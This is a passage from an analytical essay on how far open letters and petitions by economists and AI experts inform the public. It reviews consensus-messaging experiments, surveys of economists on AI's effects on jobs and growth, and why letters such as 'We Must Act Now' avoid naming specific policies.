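All of this requires the decision maker to know each adviser's leanings. Schwarzbauer, Thomas and Wagner (2019), in *Gleich und Gleich gesellt sich gern?* ("Birds of a feather flock together?"), used surveys in which German ministry officials and members of parliament named the academics who gave important policy advice between 2014 and 2018. Each respondent could name up to five economists and five academics from other disciplines, but did not sort them into camps. The researchers mapped which names appeared together, assuming that people tend to name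 advisers who are close to one another, and probably to themselves.

The researchers, one of whom (Wagner) also worked at DIW Berlin, found two groups that were stable over the years. One formed around Clemens Fuest and Hans-Werner Sinn, successive presidents of the Ifo Institute in Munich, and the other around Marcel Fratzscher, president of DIW. The non-economists were mostly legal scholars and political scientists in the Fuest group, and mostly political scientists and sociologists in the Fratzscher group. This is roughly what Calvert's model would predict if policymakers choose advisers who share their leanings, though policymakers may simply ask people they know. Policymakers who know both groups would notice a letter signed by Fuest and Fratzscher together, but most voters wouldn't know that the two professors belong to different groups.

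### Petitions as pooled information

Calvert's decision maker listens to one adviser at a time, while a petition combines the opinions of many people. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) models a petition in which each citizen has some private information about whether a policy is a good idea and can reveal it by signing or not signing. A policymaker looks at the result and decides what to do. Battaglini showed that if each citizen's information is too imprecise, the policymaker learns nothing from the petition, even if the citizens want nearly the same thing as the policymaker. This is true however many people take part, so individual errors do not necessarily cancel out in a large petition.

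Suppose a policymaker will act if 200 people sign a petition. One citizen's signature makes a difference only if exactly 199 others have signed, so a citizen who wants to influence the decision should ask what would be best in that case. With 199 signatures, the policymaker is almost undecided. A citizen who favours the policy slightly more than the policymaker does would then want it to go ahead, even if their own information weighs slightly against it, so they sign. If everyone reasons like this, the number of signatures no longer depends on what people know, and the policymaker should ignore it. The petition can inform the policymaker only if some people's private doubts are strong enough to stop them signing.

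Battaglini found that a petition can reveal everything citizens know as their number grows, if their information is precise enough and their conflict with the policymaker is small enough. When those conditions aren't met, social media may help. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020) tested this in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. When participants could share information within social groups, their decisions to protest changed significantly, a strong conflict of interest did less damage, and policymakers made better choices.

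That seems to contradict the example of the ten worriers, in which people who listened to one another were less informative, but the effect of listening depends on what people share. Policymakers get better-informed signatures when the members of a group compare separate pieces of evidence before signing, but they get only one person's opinion if that is all the group passed round. Readers cannot tell from a list of names which of these happened.

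The model describes many signatories poorly. Few people sign because they imagine being the 200th name, and the signatories of the Pause letter mostly wanted to register a general worry. But it explains why an official might reasonably discount a long list. If the text is so mild, or the signatories so keen, that they would have signed whatever the evidence showed, the official learns nothing from additional names.

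### Experiments on scientific consensus

Most experiments on how people respond to expert agreement have been about climate scientists, and one tested a real petition. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, first asked 1,000 Americans about six common arguments against climate science. The most familiar and most convincing was that scientists do not agree. The researchers took this argument from the Oregon petition, whose website claims that more than 31,000 American scientists have signed a statement that there is no evidence that human carbon dioxide emissions will cause catastrophic warming in the foreseeable future.

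They then recruited 2,167 people on Mechanical Turk and asked them, before and after reading some material, what percentage of scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. A control group did a word puzzle, and its average estimate stayed at about 72 per cent. A pie chart showing that 97 per cent of climate scientists agreed raised the average by 19.7 points, to 90 per cent. A copy of the petition, without its source, lowered it by 9.0 points. In the group that saw the chart and then the petition, the average changed by only half a point.

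Both messages can be true, because 31,000 people, few of whom study the climate, can sign a petition that 97 per cent of climate scientists disagree with. The chart gave a percentage, but the petition gave only a count, without the size of the group the signatories came from. Participants still treated the count as cancelling out the percentage.

Two further groups read a warning between the chart and the petition. The first read a short warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest disagreement, and its overall gain was 6.5 points. The second read a longer warning, which added that fewer than 1 per cent of the signatories had a background in climate or atmospheric science and that the fake names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. Its gain was 12.7 points, about two-thirds of the gain from the chart alone. So details about the signatories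 probably help readers to discount a list, though the longer warning also repeated the general message and gave people more to read.

Van der Linden and colleagues describe the pattern as strikingly similar across political parties, but one of their results doesn't fit. Among Republicans who saw the chart and then the petition, the average estimate fell by 8.0 points, almost as much as with the petition alone, while among Democrats and independents it rose slightly. There were only 390 Republicans across the six groups, so this may be chance. If it isn't, letter-writers have a serious problem, because a rival list can cancel the effect of a consensus message on one side of politics and push estimates below where they started.

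The rise of nearly 20 points is also less impressive than it sounds, because participants were asked about the number 97 shortly after reading it. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, tested the message in a setting closer to ordinary reading. Some of their 1,048 participants read a news story about climate change raising the price of beer, either with or without two sentences near the end about scientists' agreement. Others read a bare statement of the 97 per cent figure. The two sentences raised perceived consensus about as much as the bare statement did, which is encouraging for organisers who rely on press coverage. But neither version changed participants' other attitudes to climate change.

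One explanation is that readers judge the experts as well as the claim. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), based on an experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that people also infer scientists' traits from a message about consensus. A reader who is confident that AI is mostly hype might think less of sixteen laureates after seeing their names. The legal scholar Dan Kahan objects more broadly that effects found in experiments may not survive outside them, where people meet competing messages and treat their position on an issue as part of who they are. The results from the groups that saw both the chart and the petition give his objection some support, since a single opposing message removed the effect.

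### Experiments on economists

Economists seem to persuade people less than climate scientists do, though the experiments measured different things. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) reports responses to policy statements from representative samples of about 1,000 American households. In one round, three of the questions began "Nearly all economic experts agree", followed by the experts' view. Support for a carbon tax over fuel standards for cars was 23 per cent without this information and 26 per cent with it. Agreement that the North American Free Trade Agreement had made Americans better off was 46 per cent without it and 51 per cent with it. Agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55 per cent without it to 42 per cent with it.

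The researchers asked supporters of fuel standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to offset a petrol tax by cutting their other taxes. Only 17 per cent said yes. Of those who said no, 51 per cent did not trust the government to keep its promise, and 14 per cent did not trust experts. Many people therefore doubted an assumption that economists take for granted, rather than the economics itself. Similarly, a reader of "We Must Act Now" could accept all its claims about how powerful AI may become and still have no confidence that anyone can steer it.

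*Economists and public opinion* (Johnston and Ballard, 2016) reports an experiment on five economic policy issues. When the researchers told people how opinion was divided among economists, people's views changed by a small to moderate amount. Their views changed more when the researchers attributed the same kind of consensus to ordinary members of the public. Economists had less influence on symbolic issues than on technical ones. On symbolic issues, people used their trust or distrust of economists to defend the opinions they already held.

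*Inducing Feelings of Ignorance Makes People More Receptive to Expert (economist) Opinion* (Meyers, 2019) repeated part of this experiment with 204 people. Participants rated their agreement with two statements, one about trade with China and one about the gold standard, then rated it again after seeing how others had answered. Half were told that the answers came from professional economists, and half that they came from the general public. On trade with China, participants moved towards the consensus, but answers credited to economists moved them no further than answers credited to the public.

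Meyers suspected that people overestimate their own knowledge and therefore give experts no extra weight. In later studies, participants first had to explain in detail how something worked, which most people find harder than they expect. Afterwards they responded more to economists than to the public. In the pooled results of the last two studies, the response to experts relative to the public was more than twice as strong among people who had done this exercise. Few people will have done such an exercise just before reading an open letter.

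Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2024), in *I know best*, gave people a financial reason to listen to experts. In November 2020 they asked 3,000 Americans to predict whether unemployment and inflation would each rise or fall, with a chance of winning $10 for a correct answer. They then asked whether each person wanted to switch if at least 90 per cent of a group of experts had predicted the opposite. The experts were economists at the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Bank of England. They made the same predictions for the same reward, so participants had no reason to suspect them of pushing an agenda.

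Only 24 per cent followed the experts on unemployment, and 34 per cent on inflation. The pattern was similar when the experts' majority was only 60 per cent. Between 14 and 16 per cent were willing to follow other participants of about their own age. Among young, highly educated people who leaned Democratic, 40 per cent followed the experts on unemployment and almost half on inflation. Among older, less educated people who leaned Republican, the figures were 12 and 18 per cent.

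Participants could only keep or reverse their predictions, so the experiment would not have registered anyone who became less sure but stayed on the same side. Even so, remarkably few switched. A person who is 60 per cent sure of a prediction should switch if a near-unanimous panel is more than 1.5 times as likely to disagree when the prediction is wrong as when it is right, which is a modest standard for professional forecasters. Agranov and colleagues found that people with little confidence in their own predictions were also reluctant to switch, so stubbornness cannot be the main explanation. Most participants seem to have thought that the economists knew hardly more than they did. If so, sixteen economists with Nobel prizes may impress journalists and officials more than the wider public.

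### Many voices and one source

Readers who pay attention to experts still have to notice when several of them are repeating the same information. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave people several sources that agreed on a conclusion. Across four experiments, people were equally confident in the conclusion whether each source drew on separate primary evidence or all of them depended on a single primary source. An earlier conference paper on the same work, *Any consensus will do*, reported that people are insensitive to whether sources reached their conclusions independently.

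In the worked example, this mistake gives ten worriers who follow one source a ratio of 12 instead of 1.29, which raises a reader's estimate from 30 to 84 per cent when the evidence justifies only 36. Open letters are especially likely to cause it because the signatories sign an identical text, often after an invitation from a friend, and many rely on the same few datasets. To avoid it, readers would need to know how each person came to their view, which they can almost never learn from a list of names.

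### Experiments on AI

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied who signed an AI letter while keeping the text the same. In the closest test, in April 2023, the polling company YouGov randomly gave each of 1,000 American citizens one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. When the question didn't mention a letter, 57 per cent supported a pause. When it said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for one, and quoted their fears, support was 61 per cent. When it also quoted critics of the letter, support was 60 per cent.

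With only about 330 people per version, these differences could easily be chance. YouGov had also used the second version in a separate poll shortly after the Pause letter came out, and support then was 69 per cent. Support under the same wording therefore differed by eight points within a month, more than the difference between mentioning the letter and leaving it out. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans a similar question later that April. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and 51 per cent were in favour. That may show that people notice whether a letter has a thousand names or only some, but the two organisations also used different samples and answer options.

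More recent experiments have looked at related questions. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement raised perceived consensus and, through it, people's hopes for AI, their support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness. Researchers infer such indirect effects from a chain of statistical relationships. The messages also encouraged support for beneficial AI instead of warning about AI's dangers. In Zhang's *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risks from one of six types of source, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Zhang has released the raw data, which could show whether people believe a company's warning more or less than a scientist's. However, each participant saw a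 type of source, not a list of people.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested warnings on different subjects with 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. This suggests that the subject of "We Must Act Now" gave it an advantage over the Extinction statement, whoever signed it. Comparing the public response to the two letters cannot show what the signatories contributed, because the letters also differ in subject. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing people the same 88 words under different lists of names, one made up of people who regularly warn about AI and another that includes known sceptics. They could also tell half of each group how many people had declined to sign.

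## What economists say when they are surveyed

In the surveys of 2026, only a minority of economists predicted that AI would raise unemployment or reduce the number of jobs. Many of the rest were unsure whether it would. Both groups could sign "We Must Act Now", which claims only that AI "may" become radically more powerful and "could" transform the economy.

### The Wall Street Journal's panel

Few of the 16 economists in The Wall Street Journal's June 2026 survey expected AI to increase the number of jobs. Platformer counted three, but *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, by Chandar, one of the panellists, counts two and mentions 15 respondents, so one person may have skipped the question.

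The five who predicted losses were Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo, Justin Wolfers and Chandar, who has worked with Brynjolfsson on the employment of young workers. All five also thought AI more likely to replace workers than to complement them. But the question about jobs had no time horizon and did not define a net job loss. Chandar took it to be about the share of people of prime working age who have or want a job, roughly 50 years ahead. Chandar expected this share to fall mainly because AI would make people rich enough to work less, and thought it unlikely that most people would be unable to find work. That is very different from the "large-scale job displacement" in the statement. Chandar suspects that the eight who expected no change meant a very small change or a very uncertain one.

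On productivity there was no split, since every respondent expected AI to raise it.

### The Clark Center's panels

The Clark Center, part of the University of Chicago's business school, regularly polls two panels of prominent economists, one American and one European. Panellists say whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are, on a scale up to 10, and the centre weights their answers by confidence. The centre chooses the panellists, so they are not a random sample of the profession, but most of them reply. In May 2026, 41 of the 45 American panellists answered, and in late 2025, 42 of the 49 European panellists did.

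| Poll | Claim | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, May 2026 | Within ten years AI will substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries | 9% | almost two-thirds | 25% |
| US, May 2026 | Within ten years AI will hurt the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| US, late 2025 | AI will substantially raise growth in income per person within ten years | 46% | 47% | 8% |
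| Europe, late 2025 | The same | 44% | 50% | 6% |

The first two rows come from the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) and the other two from its *AI and Growth*. The economists were surest that AI would make the returns to education substantially harder to predict, with 69 per cent agreeing in May 2026.

"Uncertain" can be a firm opinion on these panels. When the centre asked about growth in 2023, Caroline Hoxby of Stanford answered "uncertain" with the maximum confidence of 10. She explained that AI replaces workers in some jobs but not in others, and that no analysis had yet convinced her.

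The panel may also have been more worried than its answers to the unemployment question suggest. People who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed, and two panellists, Erik Hurst and James Stock, told the Clark Center they would expect AI to push people out of the labour force instead. Elias Papaioannou of the London Business School made the same prediction much more firmly on the European panel.

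### A survey that asked for numbers

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking about labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

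Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and 147 finished, a response rate of about 3 per cent. After removing people who did not fit their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts, of whom 27 worked at AI companies and 25 on AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average, so the low response rate is understandable, even though experts were paid $100 an hour. The invitations also went to Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. The answers were reweighted by experience and region, but no weighting can correct for whatever made some people willing to spend a working day on the survey.

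Participants first estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI capability by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. The AI experts also thought the rapid scenario was the least likely.

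Participants then forecast the economy, first overall and then on the assumption that each scenario came true.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% |
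| Labour force participation, 2050, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% |

American labour force participation was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025 and would have fallen anyway as the population aged. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists and AI experts differ much less about jobs than about growth, with the AI experts expecting considerably more growth from rapid progress.

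The economists disagreed a great deal, which the medians do not show. When the researchers pooled the forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80 per cent of the distribution ran from 45 to 65 per cent labour force participation. The top of that range is above today's level, and the bottom would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce. The forecasts may also be skewed towards past values, because participants saw historical data before giving their figures.

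Tom Cunningham, the organiser from METR, had already looked into why forecasters disagree. The estimates in Cunningham (2025) range from an extra 0.15 percentage points of growth a year, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, to 1.5 points, from Goldman Sachs. Cunningham argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run remained when everyone assumed the same scenario for AI capabilities. Measuring AI systems more accurately, as METR does, would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

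### The statement's claims, one at a time

The first claim, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, has majority support if "may" means a realistic possibility. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent can both sign it honestly. The rapid scenario would certainly qualify, and economists on average gave it a 14 per cent chance by 2030, several years before the statement's ten years are up. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, the median estimate was that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, though it could become radically more powerful well before then.

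Few economists seem to expect a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. Their median forecast for growth under rapid AI progress is 3.5 per cent a year, below the 4.06 per cent that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Growth rates are an imperfect way to compare the two, since the Industrial Revolution was so large because growth continued for generations, but the highest forecasts give some idea of the odds. The economists' pooled forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid progress give a 10 per cent chance of growth above 8.4 per cent a year, which would double the economy in less than nine years. Multiplied by the 14 per cent chance of rapid progress, that comes to about 1.4 per cent. The true figure should be somewhat higher, since rapid progress could also begin after 2030. Even at 1.4 per cent, it is accurate to say that such a transformation "could" happen.

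The statement also says that the change could be much faster than the Industrial Revolution, which conflicts with the economists' own reasoning. They most often cited slow adoption as the reason capable AI would raise growth only modestly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity figures.

Survey results on job displacement depend on whether the term means higher unemployment or also covers workers who lose their jobs and find others, perhaps worse ones. Only 9 per cent of the American panel agreed that unemployment would rise substantially, but about half expected lower earnings potential for many skilled workers. Oliver Hart of Harvard told the Clark Center that he expected "substantial dislocation" but also that people would find other work. Forecasters who expect some harm may expect very little. In mid-2026, 52 per cent of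 a panel consulted by Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, thought AI would be at least a mild drag on US employment over the following year, yet the panel's average forecast had unemployment rising only from 4.29 per cent in July 2026 to 4.38 per cent in June 2027. These surveys support treating displacement as a serious risk, but do not establish whether it will be large.

Economists agree more about the benefits. Hardly anyone on the Clark Center's panels denied that AI would substantially raise growth, although about half were unsure. If growth rose to 3.5 per cent, the American economy would be about 25 per cent larger in 2050 than the economists' overall forecast implies. Most people would call that a major gain in living standards if it were widely shared. But in that scenario the economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of wealth by 2050, up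 from 71 per cent in 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the Karger survey, also has a standing panel called LEAP. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that LEAP members thought rapid progress could double growth in advanced economies and add ten years to life expectancy, but many doubted that people would be more satisfied with their lives. Only 60 of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were economists, and 63 were computer scientists.

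The third claim is about what people must do, so forecasts cannot confirm it. The forecasts do support the call for research, because economists who assume the same AI systems still disagree widely about the effects. When Karger and colleagues asked about specific policies, 72 per cent of the economists supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37 per cent a universal basic income and 14 per cent a job guarantee. But support for retraining does not imply support for steering, because an economist could easily want to help workers adapt to AI and still distrust attempts to adapt AI to workers.

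### Whether economists have changed their minds

Brynjolfsson told The New York Times on the day of release that there had been "a notable change in the profession". The best way to test this is to ask the same people the same question at different times, and the Clark Center has come close to doing so on growth. Its *AI and Productivity Growth* lists the votes of 38 American panellists in 2023. Weighted by confidence, 46 per cent agreed that AI would substantially raise growth, 50 per cent were uncertain and 4 per cent disagreed. In late 2025 agreement was again 46 per cent, and disagreement had risen to 8 per cent.

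The two questions cover different periods, which helps Brynjolfsson's case. In 2025 the centre asked about growth over the next ten years, whereas Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley took the 2023 question to be about the two decades after the next ten years. If the rest of the panel read the questions as he did, as many of them expected the gains within a decade in 2025 as had expected them after 2033 in the earlier survey. The 2023 panel was also far from thinking of AI as another Industrial Revolution, with only eight of the 38 agreeing that it would affect growth substantially more than the internet had.

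Surveys about jobs go back further but are harder to compare. In 2014, according to the Washington Examiner's *Economists*, more than three-quarters of the American panel agreed that automation had not reduced employment in the United States, but that question was about the past. In 2017 the Clark Center asked whether robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment if labour market institutions and training stayed the same. Potts's *Robots, Artificial Intelligence and the 'Future of Work'* describes the American answers as mixed, but leaning towards the view that the machines replace labour on the whole. The panel seems less worried now, judging by the 9 per cent of May 2026, but the 2017 question ruled out any help from policy, which probably made the answers gloomier.

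Each of these polls would miss some kinds of change. An economist who raised their estimate of the chance of mass unemployment from 2 to 20 per cent would have good reason to take AI more seriously, but might still disagree that mass unemployment will happen. Brynjolfsson may have had this kind of change in mind, and it would fit what The New York Times had reported in April.

Acemoglu, the convert whom reporters mentioned most, has been on the Clark Center's panel throughout. In 2023 he was uncertain about AI's effect on growth. By late 2025 he was one of the few panelists who disagreed that growth would rise substantially, because the applications needed to raise productivity "aren't around yet". He had also become more worried about workers by May 2026, when he wrote that a "pro-worker AI path" would avoid unemployment but that companies were not pursuing one.

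## Why the letters leave out specific policies

Economists who agree that AI may transform the economy still disagree about what governments should do. Each specific measure that organisers add to a letter, whether for governments or companies, is likely to lose them some signatories. "We Must Act Now" lists no such measures, and Axios thought the organisers had won broad agreement by "keeping the statement tight and vague".

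### How each demand shortens the list

Suppose that N people would sign a letter that only describes a problem, and that the organisers then add measures one at a time. A share p₁ of the N people accept the first measure, a share p₂ of those still willing accept the second, and so on. After k measures, the number of signatories is:

N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If 400 people are willing to sign a letter, and each of three policy measures added to it is acceptable to 60 per cent of the remaining signatories, the list falls to 240, then 144, then 86. At the same rate, a group of 16 laureates would fall to three or four.

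The figure of 86 is right only if people's views on the three measures are independent. But economists who often sign petitions fall into two camps, and someone's view of one measure usually helps to predict their view of the next. Suppose 240 of the 400 like all three measures and the other 160 dislike all three. The letter loses 160 names over the first measure and no more over the other two. It keeps 240, almost three times as many as 86, but they all come from one camp. That is a problem for organisers who want a politically mixed list, though not for those who only want a long one. Including something each camp likes may not help either, because if the 240 accept only one measure and the 160 accept only another, nobody will sign a letter that contains both.

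In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72 per cent of economists supported retraining, 37 per cent a universal basic income and 14 per cent a job guarantee. If 400 potential signatories had the same views, 288 would sign a letter asking for retraining. Only about 15 would sign a letter asking for all three measures if support for each were independent of support for the others. At most 56 would sign it in any case, because only 56 would support a job guarantee.

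These numbers are probably too low, because the formula counts anyone who objects to any part of a letter as refusing to sign. Henderson follows that rule, but many people signed the Pause letter although they had no hope of a pause. The formula also leaves out people who see no point in a vague letter but might sign one that asks for something they want. Acemoglu may have been one of them in 2026.

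### Acemoglu's part in the drafting

In a post that Noahpinion quotes, Acemoglu wrote that when the organisers approached him, he did not feel he could "sign the initial version", so he helped to revise it. He did not say which words he changed, though the steering clause was his main reason for signing.

Noah Smith thought it "a pretty good bet" that the steering clause was included to get Acemoglu to sign. Steering technology so that it complements workers is the main idea of *Power and Progress*, the book Acemoglu wrote with Simon Johnson, who also signed.

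The guess is reasonable but uncertain, because Brynjolfsson was already familiar with the idea. Wladawsky-Berger reported at the time that the research agenda accompanying Brynjolfsson's 2015 letter included looking for business models in which technology complements labour instead of replacing it. Some version of the clause may therefore have been in the first draft. Acemoglu might have asked for a stronger version, or for more cautious claims about the speed of AI progress, which he had long doubted. In any case, the organisers were willing to revise the text for a signatory they wanted.

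The clause also led McAfee not to sign. Instead of steering AI, *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* proposes building "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever challenges it brings. If Smith is right that the organisers needed the clause to get Acemoglu's signature, they gained Acemoglu and lost McAfee. That was a good exchange for a letter meant to show that economists had become more worried, because Acemoglu was a famous sceptic, whereas readers would have expected McAfee to sign alongside his long-standing co-author.

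The clause gives AI policy a direction without specifying any measures. Economists who want to tax automation can sign it, as can those who would accept only voluntary standards. The organisers thus gained one benefit of making a demand, Acemoglu's support, without choosing between the measures that divide economists.

### What the AI letters asked for

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that the organisers kept the Extinction statement to one sentence because "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the exact risks or the remedies. Even if 90 per cent of the remaining signatories had accepted each successive intervention, only about 17 out of 400 would have accepted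 all 30.

The five main AI letters since 2023 differ greatly in length and in what they demand.

| Letter | Length | What it asks for | Company heads and executives who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and seven kinds of governance measure | The heads of two smaller companies, Stability AI and Conjecture |
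| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 words, plus an introduction | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Some AI company executives, but no head of a leading developer among those the organisers highlighted |
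| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 34 principles | Labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for some executives, among other things | The organisers left out industry representatives |
| "We Must Act Now", July 2026 | 88 words | Research, and incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI | Executives at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but press reports did not name the companies' heads |

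The heads of the leading companies seem willing to sign a text about danger if it does not restrict their own plans. The Superintelligence statement is almost as short as the Extinction statement, and according to TIME its organisers also kept it minimal to attract a wide range of people. But it calls for a ban on something that several leading companies are openly trying to build. The executives the Future of Life Institute highlighted were Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, and the signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were researchers, so brevity alone does not explain who signed.

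The clearest case is Sam Altman, who criticised the Pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", then signed the Extinction statement two months later. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, pointed out that the statement, at 22 words, hardly had more nuance. Meyer thought the lack of detail was probably a big attraction for company leaders, since the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. But Altman would have made the same two choices if he sincerely feared extinction and thought the pause was badly designed, so his signature cannot show which motive he had.

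Self-interest may also explain why some people signed the Pause letter. Its signatories included Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). A halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have affected OpenAI before it affected their companies.

The two letters of 2023 don't clearly show how wording affects signatures, because other things changed between them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed only the second, but by then he had left Google, and he had avoided criticising AI companies while he worked there. Meyer noticed that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the most famous names on the Pause letter, were missing from the Extinction statement when it came out, even though its text was shorter.

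The Pro-Human AI Declaration is harder to square with the arithmetic. If each of its 34 principles had kept 98 per cent of the remaining supporters, it would still have lost half of them. Yet the people and groups behind it are politically very diverse. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn listed the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside the progressive group Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious organisations. (Dawn reported the declaration on 5 March 2026, although the Future of Life Institute's website dates it 24 March.)

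The declaration's demands fall mostly on technology companies, which had no representatives in the coalition. Left and right can agree on criminal liability for technology executives more easily than on a tax their own supporters would pay. "We Must Act Now" was meant to be signed by people from AI companies as well, so it could not win agreement by aiming its demands at those companies.

### The economists who named a tax

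In January 2019, 45 American economists published a letter with five recommendations for climate policy, and more than 3,000 others had signed it within about a month. All of the original signatories had won a Nobel prize, chaired the Federal Reserve or the President's Council of Economic Advisers, or served as Treasury secretary. The text of the Climate Leadership Council's *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends* is much more specific than any sentence in "We Must Act Now":

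1. The United States should tax carbon emissions, as the most cost-effective way to reduce them.
2. The tax should rise every year until the country meets its emissions goals, and it should not increase the government's total revenue.
3. A sufficiently high tax should replace less efficient regulations.
4. A border adjustment should protect American firms from competitors in countries without a similar policy.
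5. The government should return all the revenue to citizens in equal payments.

Noah Kaufman, of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, compared these five points with the economic literature in *Leading Economists Offer 5 Carbon Tax Recommendations* (2019). He counted three and a half of them as basic economics on which there was little or no disagreement, and the rest as judgements about policy. For example, economists have good reasons for a tax that rises steadily, but no agreed reason to give all the money back. Most studies suggest that using the money to cut other taxes would be better for the economy as a whole.

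Few economists would refuse to sign a letter because of a settled point. If 98 per cent of the remaining economists accept each of four such points, a list of 400 falls only to 369. Most of the lost signatures would be due to the equal payments, but some people who disliked the payments signed anyway. Baltensperger reports in *The Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends and the Green New Deal* that Tyler Cowen signed despite thinking that the payments made the tax look like a "free lunch". John Cochrane would have preferred to cut other taxes, but thought the payments would at least stop politicians from spending the money on wasteful green projects.

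The drafters also avoided the dispute most likely to split economists along party lines. Their second point calls for a revenue-neutral tax "to avoid debates over the size of government". Few petitions on taxes and spending draw signatures from both conservatives and liberals. Many conservatives would probably have refused to sign if the carbon tax had paid for new programmes, and many liberals might have refused if it had paid for income tax cuts.

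Even this letter left out the most difficult details. Kaufman thought the two most consequential decisions were the tax rate and which other policies to add, change or drop, and the statement settles neither. The economists could therefore endorse the tax without agreeing on its size. Cochrane noted that a tax equal to the estimated harm from each ton of carbon dioxide would be fairly small. A tax high enough to end the use of fossil fuels would be very large, but it would eventually pay citizens little, because few emissions would be left to tax. A separate document associated with the statement proposed starting at about $40 a ton.

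Economists had also had a long time to settle on an instrument for climate policy. In 1997, some 2,500 economists, including eight laureates, signed a climate statement that supported either carbon taxes or the auction of emission permits. By 2019, according to Maiello and Gural, most economists in a recent expert poll preferred a tax to tradable permits. In 2026, economists had no comparable instrument for AI and jobs, and were still arguing about how to measure which jobs were exposed.

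Signatories in 2019 could also compare the tax with rival plans. The historian of economics Beatrice Cherrier, whom Baltensperger cites, thought the 1997 statement was probably meant to inform the public, while the 2019 one was part of a contest between climate policies. Within weeks of the 2019 statement's release, Democrats in Congress proposed the Green New Deal, a large public investment programme. Cochrane argued that the demands on government to act were overwhelming, and that a tax would do less damage than regulations or subsidies. An economist who dislikes every proposed measure may still sign a letter for the least bad one, but only if something worse seems likely otherwise.

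Cochrane, who had signed a letter calling for a large new carbon tax, responded to "We Must Act Now" with "You must be kidding". His reactions are consistent because the carbon letter specified what the government would do and where the money would go. The AI statement named no particular policy and called on policymakers to steer a technology before, in his view, they had "any idea what they're doing". Vague wording can deter economists who distrust government from signing, which may partly explain why the 2026 list seems to have so few of them.

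### What the 2015 letter recommended

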